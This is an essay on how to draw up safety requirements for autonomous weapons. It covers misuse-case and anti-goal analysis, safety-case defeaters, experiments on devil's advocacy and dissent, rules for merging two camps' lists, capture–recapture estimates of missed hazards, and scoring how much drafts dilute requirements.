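Developers often describe a planned system through use cases, which are step-by-step accounts of what somebody does with it. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl add misuse cases, which are sequences of actions that end in loss for the organisation or another stakeholder. The analyst lists the ordinary uses first, then the likely misusers and what they might do, and finally checks which ordinary functions each misuse would exploit. In their example of an online shop, a crook can flood the system without breaking into anything by repeatedly registering as a new customer.

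Each description also lists the conditions the misuse depends on. If the blue team removes one of these conditions, that kind of misuse becomes impossible. For instance, an enemy might send the weapon a false stop command. This works only if the weapon obeys any signal in the right format, so the blue team can add a requirement that the weapon verify the sender.

Sindre and Opdahl treat what must not happen as a requirement and how to prevent it as a design question. A critic can therefore raise a valid objection without knowing how to fix the problem. They also point out that the real cost of a function includes the cost of protecting it, and that dropping the function is sometimes best. They had tried the method only on several small examples and called for trials in industry.

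*Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (van Lamsweerde, 2004) starts from the system's goals. The analyst negates a goal to get an anti-goal, something an attacker might want, then asks who would benefit from it, why they would want it and how they could achieve it. Each line of questioning ends at a step the attacker can take or a weakness in the software.

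The method builds on a logical definition of an obstacle. A condition O obstructs a goal G, given known facts about the world (Dom), if:

- O and Dom together imply that G fails
- Dom does not already rule out O

A referee could use the same two conditions to screen out objections that do not threaten the goal or that describe something that cannot happen.

One of van Lamsweerde's examples is a banking website whose goal is that no unauthorised person knows both an account number and its PIN. A thief who knows an account number can try one PIN after another, so banks usually allow only about three attempts per account. But a thief can also pick one PIN and try it on many accounts. The limit does not stop this, because the thief needs only one attempt at each account. Researchers had reported a real attack of this kind. A red team that negated the goal and worked through both cases would have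 found this attack before it happened.

Asking who benefits is especially useful for finding paper compliance. The anti-goal for the stop command is that an attack continues even though the operator wants to end it. The enemy could benefit from this, but so could a commander who does not want a junior operator to abort an important mission. The commander needs no technical skill to bring this about, because a standing order that operators ask permission first is enough. This yields a requirement that the two rounds missed: "The operator must not need anyone's permission to call off an attack."

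One of van Lamsweerde's countermeasures is "goal weakening", which means relaxing a goal until the threat no longer conflicts with it. This can be sensible when a goal is impossibly strict, but it also makes it easy to dilute the requirements. The blue team could have answered the jamming objection by adding "unless the commander judges the mission essential", and the weapon would have continued its attack with nobody able to stop it. The referee should therefore mark every amendment that permits something the previous draft prohibited.

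Each countermeasure can create new weaknesses, as the safe area did. Van Lamsweerde leaves open when the cycle ends, and had applied the method to only four cases. The teams could stop after a round that produces no new hazard, even if they still disagree about wording.

### Recording doubts in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers call a recorded doubt about such an argument a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds: doubts about a claim, about the evidence for it, and about the inference that connects the two.

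Suppose the manufacturer claims that its weapon reliably obeys the stop command, and its evidence is that the weapon passed all 20 tests. A red team could attack the claim by showing that a weapon ignored the command during an exercise last month. It could attack the evidence by showing that the log recorded when the operator pressed the button, but not when the weapon turned away. Or it could accept the evidence and attack the inference, because a weapon that ignored 14% of commands would still pass 20 tests in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence, the manufacturer would need about 300 successes in a row.

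These doubts need different answers, so the referee should record which part of the argument each one targets. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card that lists the source of the doubt, the reasons for it, the exchange between challenger and defender, and whether the doubt is open, mitigated or residual (meaning that some risk remains). They have tried the cards on two systems but have not yet studied how other people use them. The number of closed objections is a poor measure of a red-team exercise, because a team can record many trivial doubts and resolve them all to make its argument look robust. Gohar and colleagues warn against this practice, which they call "defeater hacking".

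A set of requirements can also be inadequate even if each one withstands the red team's criticism. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends building a "countercase", a full argument that the system's main safety claim is false. The red team could describe a weapon that meets every requirement and still destroys a bus full of civilians. If the scenario is credible, the requirements are missing a hazard.

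*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to frontier AI. The researchers expect developers to argue for the safety of their own systems, as a defence lawyer argues for a client, and want challengers to argue the other side. The case would be criticised first by the developer's own team, then by colleagues who had not worked on it, and then by outsiders. The team would revise the case after each stage and record unresolved doubts.

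As evidence for the outside stage, Barrett and colleagues cite a review of a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered that the system could launch by accident. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. This is one practitioner's account, but the hazard it describes was serious.

Barrett and colleagues also show why a referee should not dismiss small doubts one at a time. They examined a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, a developer who wants 95% confidence in the conclusion needs about 99.3% confidence in each one, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

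### Experiments on structured conflict

Management researchers have compared consensus groups with groups that build disagreement into their decisions. In a consensus group, members discuss a problem until they agree. In devil's advocacy, one subgroup makes a proposal and another criticises it. In dialectical inquiry, the second subgroup develops a rival plan from opposing assumptions, and the two then debate. A red team that only attacks the blue team's draft resembles a devil's advocate, while two camps that each write their own draft are closer to dialectical inquiry.

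David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared the three methods in 1986 by having groups analyse a business case. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions from both conflict methods higher than those from the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions, but the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision. Schweiger and Sandberg's 1989 follow-up, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, suggests a reason for the difference in quality. Groups that used either conflict method did better than their own members' average, whereas consensus groups did not.

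Later experiments gave mixed results on which conflict method is better and how people feel about it. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game, using 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. Dialectical inquiry groups set higher budgets for plant investment and research than all the other groups, and participants were more satisfied with both conflict methods than with consensus. But the experiment had only two groups of managers per method, and a larger research budget shows a longer planning horizon but not necessarily a better decision. In Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, which used 25 groups, devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer.

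Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from five decades and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. The experimental groups were mostly students and the field groups mostly working managers, so the people and their tasks may explain some of the difference.

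This is reasonably good evidence that organised criticism improves a group's decisions, but none of these studies counted the hazards in a set of safety requirements. Participants' satisfaction also matters, because those who dislike the process may refuse to support the resulting list. The evidence on satisfaction is mixed, so organisers should ask their own participants how satisfied they are.

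### Can staff stand in for real critics?

Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that employees asked to play the critics would be less useful than people who sincerely hold the critics' views. Using employees would still save a company trouble, because they already know the system, have signed confidentiality agreements, and won't go to the press.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation an injured person should get. They exchanged arguments with what they thought were other group members, but the experimenters had written all the arguments in advance. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. In some groups, another member argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments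 were identical in both cases, so any difference in reactions had to come from whether participants thought the dissenter was sincere. Participants who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for their original view, whereas sincere dissent encouraged them to consider other possibilities.

That experiment left the devil's advocate's real opinion unknown. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it and one whose opinion was unknown. The sincere dissenter outperformed all three, judged by the number and quality of the solutions that groups proposed. Even someone who believed the arguments was less effective when the group saw them as part of an assigned role. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and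 Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that you can't argue with someone who is pretending.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar result in an experiment with 201 employees and managers. They formed groups of three, some whose members all favoured the same option and some whose members disagreed, and had some groups use devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that confirmed their preference.

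Organisers of a requirements exercise should therefore invite real critics and let them argue as themselves. Calling a critic a "devil's advocate" could weaken the effect. Staff can still look for loopholes in the wording, since it doesn't matter who finds them, and an engineer who has worked on the stop command may find more than a campaigner would. Nemeth's results concern how well other people think when they hear dissent, which matters most when the blue team has to look for hazards that nobody has yet named.

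### The science court

The best-known proposal to use such a procedure in public policy came from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz. According to Jurs's *Science Court* (2010), he proposed it in 1967, and a vigorous public debate followed in the mid-1970s, when people saw growing partisan influence on science. Advocates for each side of a technical dispute would present their evidence to scientifically trained judges who did not work in the disputed field. The judges would report on the facts, including any that remained uncertain, but would not recommend a policy. Martin's *The Proposed "Science Court"* (1977) defended the model, illustrated it with an imagined case, and suggested refinements.

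The judges in a science court would have more power than the referee in a red-team exercise, who only keeps the record. That power could be useful for some open objections. The court could hear evidence on whether one operator can supervise four weapons, for example, but it could not decide how much military usefulness a country should give up to keep a human in control.

Critics of the court objected that facts and values do not separate cleanly. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, answered that it is enough to remove blatant value judgements from statements of fact. Values that all sides share can stay, as can those too subtle to affect a practical decision. For example, everyone in a dispute over weapons agrees that killing civilians is bad, so a test report can use the word "error" even if it carries that judgement.

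This answer is less convincing where the camps disagree about the burden of proof. In *The Separation of Facts and Values*, Kantrowitz (1995) argued that people test their hopes but respond to their fears with restrictions that often prevent a test, so "many hopes do not survive testing, but fears accumulate." This may be true of many technologies, but it also favours going ahead and finding out. An opponent of autonomous weapons would reply that testing this particular hope could kill people.

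The 20 successful tests of the stop command show how the burden of proof can enter a factual finding. A court could report that it found no evidence that the weapon ignores commands, or that it found no proof that the weapon obeys them reliably. Both statements are accurate, but advocates would quote the first and critics the second. The court could avoid much of the problem by reporting that the weapon obeyed 20 commands out of 20, which is consistent with a failure rate anywhere from zero to about 14%. The people who write the requirement would then have to state what failure rate they would accept.

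## Combining the two lists and measuring what is gained or lost

After the camps have criticised each other's drafts, the analyst has two lists of requirements and a set of objections that neither side will drop, and needs a rule for what goes into the final list. To judge whether mixing the camps was worthwhile, the analyst must estimate how many hazards the final list covers and how much weaker its requirements have become.

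### Five ways to combine the lists

The analyst can apply a union rule, which keeps every requirement that at least one camp proposes, or a consensus rule, which keeps only those that no participant rejects. The camps can also take a majority vote, attach conditions to the disputed items, or sign a common core of requirements and publish their dissents beside it.

Many requirements don't conflict. For example, the combined list can keep both the critics' requirement about live images and the advocates' requirement about where an aborted weapon may land. The rule for combining the lists matters when the camps want different numbers or contradictory actions, or when one camp rejects a requirement outright. The figures in this table are illustrative.

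| Rule | Critics want fresh images every 2 minutes, advocates every 15 | Critics want a jammed weapon to turn back, advocates want it to carry on | Only one camp wants the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 2 minutes applies | Both stay, and no weapon can comply | It stays |
| Consensus | 15 minutes applies, if the critics will sign it | Both go, and nothing covers jamming | It goes |
| Majority vote | The larger camp's figure applies | The larger camp's version applies | It stays if that camp is larger |
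| Conditions | 2 minutes over land, 15 over open sea | Turn back over land, carry on over open sea | It applies once an agreed trigger occurs |
| Core with dissents | 15 minutes in the core, 2 in the critics' dissent | Each camp publishes its own version | It appears in that camp's dissent |

When the camps differ only over a number, the union rule gives the strictest figure, because a weapon that meets the two-minute limit also meets the fifteen-minute one. The consensus rule gives the laxest. Both rules fail when the camps call for contradictory actions. The consensus rule then imposes no duty, so a manufacturer can do as it likes. The union rule imposes two incompatible duties, and the manufacturer will probably choose the cheaper one and blame the list, so an analyst who uses this rule has to check for contradictions before publishing.

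The consensus rule also rejects more requirements as the group grows. If each of 20 participants has an independent 5% chance of rejecting a requirement, it passes only 36% of the time. The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons work by consensus among many more than 20 participants.

Majority voting makes the result depend on who has the most seats, and it can produce a list that no weapon could meet. Suppose the participants form three equal factions and vote on three requirements: the weapon must send live images throughout an attack, keep radio silence within 20 kilometres of enemy air defences, and be able to attack targets inside that zone. Any two of these are compatible, but all three are not. If each faction supports a different pair, every requirement passes with two-thirds of the vote.

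Conditions often work well because people in many disputes are thinking of different situations, as with the experts who had land and sea in mind. The condition can also be a future event, such as a test result that both camps treat as a crux.

Published dissents aren't binding, but they keep a rejected requirement and the reasons for it on record, so that a regulator or court can adopt it later. They also show readers how much the signatories gave up to reach agreement. A common core with dissents seems the best default for a group that has no power to impose anything, although people who can publish a dissent may be less willing to compromise.

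### How West German researchers merged nine value trees

*Structuring West Germany's energy objectives* (Keeney, Renn and von Winterfeldt, 1987) applies the union rule to groups that were bitterly divided over nuclear power. The researchers wanted a list of criteria for judging energy systems that would be both comprehensive and politically legitimate. They drew up a "value tree" for each group, in which general aims branch into narrower ones and end in criteria that can be measured or at least rated. In the tree of the Federation of German Industries, for example, "energy systems security" branches into technical security, which includes accidents during operation.

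*Die Wertbaumanalyse*, by Keeney, Renn and colleagues, gives a fuller account. The government-funded project was based at the nuclear research centre in Jülich. In April 1982 the centre wrote to ten organisations, including the industry federation, a large electricity company, a power-plant manufacturer, the trade unions, both main churches and several environmental groups. Interviews lasted one to three hours, usually with one or two people from each organisation. The researchers sent each organisation a draft of its value tree and corrected the draft twice.

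To merge the trees, they pooled all the entries, removed duplicates and sorted the rest under eight headings, such as health and safety, political effects and security of supply. They then compared each original tree branch by branch with the merged one to see what they had missed. Anyone combining lists of requirements could use the same check to catch items wrongly removed as duplicates.

The groups had largely specialised. Environmental groups had worked out the environmental and social branches in detail, energy companies the economic ones, and industry associations the effects on the market economy. Keeney and colleagues compare the merger to sawing the main branch off each tree and building an artificial tree from the pieces. This gives limited support to the hope that opposed camps notice different things, because the trees contain values rather than hazards, and one or two people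 can't speak for everyone in an organisation with millions of members.

The groups agreed easily on the merged tree. Renn (1986), in *Decision Analytic Tools for Resolving Uncertainty in the Energy Debate*, explains that any group could give an item a weight of zero, so it lost nothing by letting another group's concerns onto the list. Legal requirements are different, because a manufacturer has to obey them even if it thinks they are pointless. The study therefore shows that opponents can assemble a joint list of criteria to consider, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would accept a joint list of requirements.

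The hard choices came later, and people other than the groups' representatives made most of them. The representatives lacked the time to turn the criteria into measurable indicators, so the researchers did it. Seventeen experts estimated the economic, social and political effects of four energy scenarios at a two-day Delphi seminar. Then 24 panels of about 25 randomly chosen citizens weighed the criteria against each other. Renn saw no legitimate way to combine people's weights into a single weight for society, and passed the results to politicians as information.

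Some disputes already arose while the researchers were building the tree, including whether nature matters in itself or only because pollution makes people ill. The researchers listed damage to nature and damage to health from pollution separately, so that each side could find its own reason in the tree. The same approach works for requirements, since two camps can accept a limit on emissions without agreeing on why it matters.

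Keeney and colleagues deliberately left six things out of the merged tree and explain why. One was the distinction between normal operation and accidents, which appeared in several groups' trees, including the power-plant manufacturer's. The researchers considered it irrelevant to the person harmed and thought a separate entry for catastrophes covered the rest. The same omission would be serious in a list of safety requirements, because a filter that limits routine emissions does not prevent a meltdown.

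One of the ten organisations, the federation of citizens' environmental groups, never took part. Renn names it as one of the two most controversial organisations invited, yet he assumes that the merged tree accounts for all German viewpoints on energy, which seems too generous. The merged list also became long, and one official who received it complained that "too much is too much". A regulator who receives a long merged list of requirements may shorten it without asking either camp.

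### Do reviewers with different viewpoints find different faults?

Software engineers have tested a similar idea by experiment. In perspective-based reading, each inspector looks for defects in a requirements document from one viewpoint, such as the user's, the developer's or the tester's. Basili, Green and colleagues tried this with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The technique did better than the developers' usual way of reading where the difference was statistically significant. But this comparison can't isolate the benefit of mixing viewpoints, because the technique also gives inspectors detailed instructions, which may make them read more carefully.

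Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) compared the three viewpoints in *Are the perspectives really different?*. They gave ten graduate students the user's viewpoint, ten the designer's and ten the tester's. The groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found or in which ones. The results suggest that a team with several viewpoints may find no more defects than a team with one.

Trials of a related technique, in which each inspector looks for one type of fault, have also had mixed results. An independent replication found no benefit, but it confirmed that meeting to pool faults after individual reading does not raise the detection rate. The second finding is a reason for critics and advocates to write their lists separately and use meetings for criticism and bargaining.

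The student experiment is stronger evidence against assigning viewpoints than against consulting real camps. A student who plays a tester for an afternoon still has the same training as the student who plays a user. An air force engineer and a human rights lawyer bring different knowledge, and the West German groups specialised without anyone telling them to. Background also matters more for some faults than for others. Any careful reader can spot a contradiction between two pages, but thinking of a bus that stops to pick up soldiers requires knowing how people travel in a war zone.

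Still, an analyst shouldn't take it for granted that two camps see different hazards, and should check how much their separate first drafts overlap.

### A two-camp model

The following model uses invented numbers to show when it helps to mix reviewers from the two camps. It assumes two equally common types of hazard. Reviewers from the critics' camp find 60% of the first type, such as harm to bystanders, and 10% of the second, such as hazards that arise in operating the weapon. Reviewers from the advocates' camp find 10% of the first type and 60% of the second. Each reviewer therefore finds 35% of all hazards. The model also assumes that whether one reviewer finds a given hazard has no effect on whether another does.

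Two critics working separately miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the hazards to bystanders and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the operating hazards, so they find 84% and 19%, or 51.5% overall. A critic and an advocate miss 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of each type, so they find 64%. Replacing one critic with an advocate raises the share of hazards found by 12.5 percentage points without adding a reviewer.

Then the negotiation begins. The critic and the advocate both find 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of the hazards, and only one of them finds the other 58%. Suppose that requirements for hazards found by both always survive, while each of the rest survives with probability *q*. The final list covers:

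0.06 + 0.58*q*

This is more than 51.5% only if *q* exceeds about 0.78, so the mixed pair does better than two like-minded reviewers as long as the camps lose less than about a fifth of their one-sided requirements. Under a pure union rule, *q* is 1 and the mixed pair does better. If each camp strikes out whatever only the other proposed, *q* is 0 and the list covers 6% of the hazards.

The threshold depends on the assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal:

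| Assumption | Single camp's coverage | Mixed coverage before losses | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above (60% and 10%) | 51.5% | 64% | 0.78 |
| Weaker specialisation (50% and 20%) | 55.5% | 60% | 0.91 |
| No specialisation (35% and 35%) | 57.8% | 57.8% | Mixing never wins |
| Stronger specialisation (70% and 0%) | 45.5% | 70% | 0.65 |
| Four reviewers instead of two | 65.9% | 87% | 0.70 |
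| Reviewers from the same camp find identical hazards | 35% | 64% | 0.50 |
| The regulator adopts only 70% of a single camp's list | 36% | 64% | 0.52 |

The row without specialisation corresponds to what Regnell and colleagues found with their students. In that case, the mixed pair covers no more than a matched pair and can only lose by negotiating.

The last row corrects what is probably the model's least realistic assumption. A government that wants the weapon may ignore much of a list that critics write alone, even if the list includes all their requirements. The advocates' own list may be easier to adopt. An analyst should therefore compare the negotiated list with what would be adopted from each camp's list without negotiation, rather than with the full list.

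The result also depends on the balance between hazards that critics tend to find and those that advocates tend to find. If more than about 69% are of the critics' type, two critics find more than the mixed pair even when nothing gets lost. At 80%, two critics would find 71% of all hazards and two advocates would find 32%. The mixed pair finds 64% whatever the balance. Since nobody knows the balance beforehand, mixing the camps partly serves to protect against choosing the wrong one.

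The model counts all hazards equally, but losing the one requirement that prevents a massacre is worse than losing ten trivial ones. It also treats a requirement as either present or absent, so one that survives only as a vague recommendation would count in full. *q* therefore needs a better measure than the number of surviving entries.

### Estimating what both camps missed

The model's percentages are based on a known number of hazards. With real lists, the overlap can help us estimate that number. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake in the same way, using a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and count how many are marked.

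Suppose critics list 40 hazards, advocates list 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The union has 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 hazards. The advocates found 10 of the critics' 40, or a quarter. If they also found a quarter of all hazards, their 25 must be a quarter of the total:

Estimated total = 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

On this estimate, 45 hazards are on neither list and the union is 55% complete.

The estimate is rough even when the method's assumptions hold. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer a range to a single figure because it gives more information. A standard correction for small samples gives a 95% range here of about 60 to 130 hazards. The estimate also depends on how the analyst matches entries. A sensor that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and one that mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier could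 count as one hazard or two. Matching two more pairs would raise the overlap to 12 and lower the estimate to 83, while matching two fewer would raise the estimate to 125.

Capture–recapture also assumes that a hazard on one camp's list is no more or less likely to be on the other's. Camps that look in different places break this assumption. Their lists overlap less, which makes the estimated total too high. In the two-camp model with 100 hazards, a critic and an advocate would each find 35 and share 6, so the estimate would be 35 × 35 ÷ 6, or about 204. Two critics would also find 35 each but share 18.5 on average, giving an estimate of about 66.

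An analyst who trusted these figures would rank the lists in the wrong order. The mixed pair's list would look 31% complete when it covers 64% of the hazards, and the critics' list would look 78% complete when it covers 51.5%. Capture–recapture is therefore a bad way to decide whether to include a second camp, because it gives higher completeness estimates when reviewers think alike.

Shared sources lower the estimated total number of hazards. Suppose both camps copy the same ten new hazards from one accident report. The lists grow to 50 and 35, and the overlap to 20. The union now has 65 hazards instead of 55, but the estimated total falls from 100 to 87.5. The shared report therefore makes the combined list look closer to complete than it is.

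Software engineers have used capture–recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Their results suggest that two lists are too few for a reliable estimate. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no model is accurate enough and the estimates are much too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates and proposed correcting them with a factor based on past experience. The estimates are probably low because every inspector finds the easy faults, which increases the overlap and makes it seem that few faults remain.

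Most evaluations that Petersson and colleagues reviewed recommend a model that allows some faults to be easier to find than others. An analyst could use it with at least four separate lists, two from critics and two from advocates. The model would still suit opposed camps poorly, because it assumes that a fault that is easy for one person to find is easy for everyone, and a hazard that is obvious to a lawyer may be invisible to an engineer.

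A more direct check compares the union with hazards from a source that neither camp used. If accident investigators' files on similar machines describe 30 hazards and the union includes 21 of them, the union is 70% complete for hazards of that kind. A new technology has few accidents on file, so the analyst might instead ask a third group, such as insurers or army doctors, to list hazards, and then count how many the union already includes. In either case, the analyst adds the missing hazards to the union.

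### Scoring dilution between drafts

The analyst measures how much force the requirements lose by comparing each one in the final text with the camps' first drafts. In standards, "shall" marks a duty, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, so some losses are easy to spot from a change of verb. The scheme below starts each requirement at a score of 1 and multiplies that score by a number below 1 for each kind of weakening. The multipliers shown are placeholders, and the camps should agree on the actual values before they see the final draft.

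| Change | What it looks like | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing in the new draft covers the point | 0 |
| Duty becomes advice | "Shall turn back" becomes "should turn back" | 0.2 |
| Outcome becomes paperwork | "Must turn back within 30 seconds" becomes "the maker must document its approach to jamming" | 0.3 |
| Exception added | "Unless the commander judges the mission essential" | 0.5 |
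| Test removed | Inspectors no longer have to try the stop command without warning | 0.6 |

Suppose ten requirements came from only one camp. In the final text, four are unchanged, two have become advice, one has become paperwork, one has gained an exception, one no longer has a test and one is missing. Their scores add up to 4 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0 = 5.8, so the average is 0.58.

This average can serve as *q* in the two-camp model. With *q* at 0.58, the mixed list provides 0.06 + 0.58 × 0.58, or about 40% coverage at full force, compared with 51.5% for a single camp. Counting entries would instead put *q* at 0.9, because nine of the ten requirements are still on the list, and would wrongly suggest that mixing the camps had improved coverage. The conclusion doesn't depend on these exact multipliers. If advice counted for 0.5, paperwork for 0.6, and an exception or a lost test for 0.8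 each, the average would be 0.72, still below the threshold of 0.78.

If a new scope clause exempts weapons with a human supervisor, the coder should lower the score of the whole list. The analyst should also count changes that make requirements stricter, such as a shorter time limit, and report them alongside the losses.

Coders who expect requirements to be diluted will tend to find dilution. One remedy is to show two coders each pair of wordings in random order, without saying which came first, and ask which is stricter. They can test their answer by looking for a case that one wording forbids and the other allows. Recording the reason for each change also helps, because removing or weakening a requirement is sometimes an improvement. For example, a camp corrects a mistake when it drops a rule requiring a jammed weapon to cut its motor in mid-air.

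The largest practical difficulty is dividing a legal text into comparable units. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) did this for the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. They split the text at its smallest numbered points and then at each "shall", "must" or "may", which gave 111 candidates. They then removed permissions, introductory phrases, duties of bodies such as the European Commission, and an article that only says the others apply, leaving 87 requirements.

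Four raters, all from the same company, sorted these requirements by what each one demands. When the raters disagreed, the votes of those who felt more confident counted for more.

| Type of requirement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses a risk specific to AI, such as biased training data | 27 | 31% |
| Demands a process, such as a risk management system | 40 | 46% |
| Demands a document, such as instructions for use | 20 | 23% |

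Schnitzer and colleagues coded only one version of the Act, so their figures can't show whether it was diluted. They point out that EU product safety law normally sets broad duties and leaves the technical details to standards bodies. Process duties can still be strong. All 18 requirements in the article on risk management fall into the process category, yet that article obliges providers to deal with every foreseeable risk, which covers more than any list of named risks would.

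Applying the same method to the Commission's original proposal and the final text could detect dilution. A fall in the share of requirements that address a risk directly would be a warning sign, and the scoring scheme would show which provisions caused it. The coders would have to keep the permissions that Schnitzer and colleagues removed, because negotiators can weaken a duty by changing "shall" to "may" or by adding a sentence about what a provider may leave out. The coders would also have to match provisions by hazard before counting them, because splitting one sentence into three numbered points triples the number of requirements without adding any protection.

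The raters agreed least on whether a requirement addresses an AI risk. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.61 on that question and 0.73 on whether a requirement demands a document. Small shifts between drafts could therefore come from the raters rather than from changes in the text. All four raters had backgrounds in AI engineering or research, so a comparison of drafts would be more convincing if the raters included a critic and an advocate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would be a good text to try because its drafters published several versions.

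## Autonomous weapons: requirements from opponents and defenders

People have argued publicly over autonomous weapons since at least 2012, and both opponents and defenders have set out in writing what they want. In 2019, seven experts with differing views agreed on a roadmap that began with a moratorium on most weapons that target people. Governments have found it harder to agree. In Geneva, where any one country can block a decision, they agreed in September 2026 on a text of mostly general duties, and in November they put off deciding whether the eventual agreement will be legally binding. Negotiators dropped several specific safeguards along the way, some on a single day.

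### The case against

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School, called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Much of its case rests on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, which is difficult when fighters wear no uniform and can be identified only by their behaviour. In one of the report's examples, a frightened mother runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could understand what is happening, but a machine might register only one person running towards it and two people with weapons.

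Attackers must also avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Human Rights Watch argues that this proportionality test requires judgement about circumstances no programmer can foresee. Its report *Mind the Gap* (2015) adds that nobody may be accountable when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. The commander may have been unable to predict the attack, the programmer did not intend it, and punishing the machine is pointless. The group also objects that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, so letting it decide to take one violates the victim's dignity.

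These arguments lead to different kinds of requirement. Distinction and proportionality are partly matters of performance, so a test could in principle show that a weapon meets the standard. Accountability requires a named person to be responsible for each attack. Dignity requires a prohibition that applies however well the weapon performs in tests. A critic who wants a permanent ban on targeting people must therefore either use the dignity argument or predict that no machine will ever pass the tests.

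### What Arkin would require of the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He argues that soldiers' own record is poor, citing a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them unnecessarily. A robot does not panic or want revenge, and it can risk destruction while it makes sure of a target. Arkin's argument is about future machines in narrow settings, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper, and he does not claim that machines can replace a soldier's judgement in general.

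In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin turns the claim into a design. Software called an ethical governor checks each proposed attack. It allows the attack only if the weapon's orders require it and no legal rule forbids it, so the default is to hold fire. The governor then estimates the civilian harm from each available munition and picks the least harmful option, or blocks the attack if every option would do too much harm. Another component compares the actual damage with the estimate and locks munitions for the rest of the mission if the damage is much worse. A human must explicitly accept responsibility for the mission before it begins.

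Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulation based on a real incident in which American forces saw Taliban fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor withheld fire because of the cemetery. But the simulation supplied the facts about the place and the people, which a real weapon would have to work out from its sensors. The trial is therefore good evidence that software can apply a rule when given the facts, but almost no evidence that it could recognise a mother running after her children.

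We can turn Arkin's promise into a performance test in which the weapon must obey the law at least as well as soldiers facing the same scenarios. But nobody has a reliable error rate for soldiers, and a manufacturer who chooses the scenarios can pick easy ones.

### Who has to prove what

The two sides also dispute who must supply this evidence, and the answer can differ between fielding a weapon and banning it forever. A manufacturer who wants to field a weapon controls the test data and makes the risky choice, so it seems reasonable to put the burden on the manufacturer. A permanent ban based on performance assumes that no future machine could pass, which opponents cannot prove. Arkin has favoured a moratorium over a ban for this reason. A moratorium keeps the weapons out of use until somebody produces the evidence, but it does not address objections based on dignity.

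Opponents can also overlook the benefits a ban would give up. In *The Better Instincts of Humanity* (2021), Natalia Jevglevskaja and Rain Liivoja argue that the Geneva talks focused far more on the risks of autonomous weapons than on their possible military and humanitarian advantages, and that this made a settlement less likely. Earlier weapons raised similar disputes. In 1925, the year governments agreed to prohibit the use of gas in war, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane defended mustard gas as more humane than shells because it killed a much smaller share of the people it injured.

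Overlooking a benefit such as accuracy can also mean overlooking a hazard, in this case the civilians whom a less accurate weapon would kill. An analyst could turn that hazard into a requirement such as "Before firing unguided shells near civilians, a commander must check whether a more accurate weapon is available." This requirement would apply to the weapons an army already has, which critics of autonomous weapons rarely discuss.

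The table sorts some requirements that follow from the two camps' arguments, in simplified wording.

| Requirement | Source |
|---|---|
| The weapon must hold fire if it cannot tell whether a target is lawful. | Both camps |
| It must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. | Both camps |
| A named person must answer for every attack. | Both camps |
| It must not select people as targets. | Critics only |
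| A human must keep meaningful control over each use of force. | Critics only |
| In trials, it must obey the law at least as well as soldiers do. | Advocates only |
| It must risk its own destruction rather than fire on an uncertain target. | Advocates only |
| It must stop using a munition that does far more civilian harm than predicted. | Advocates only |

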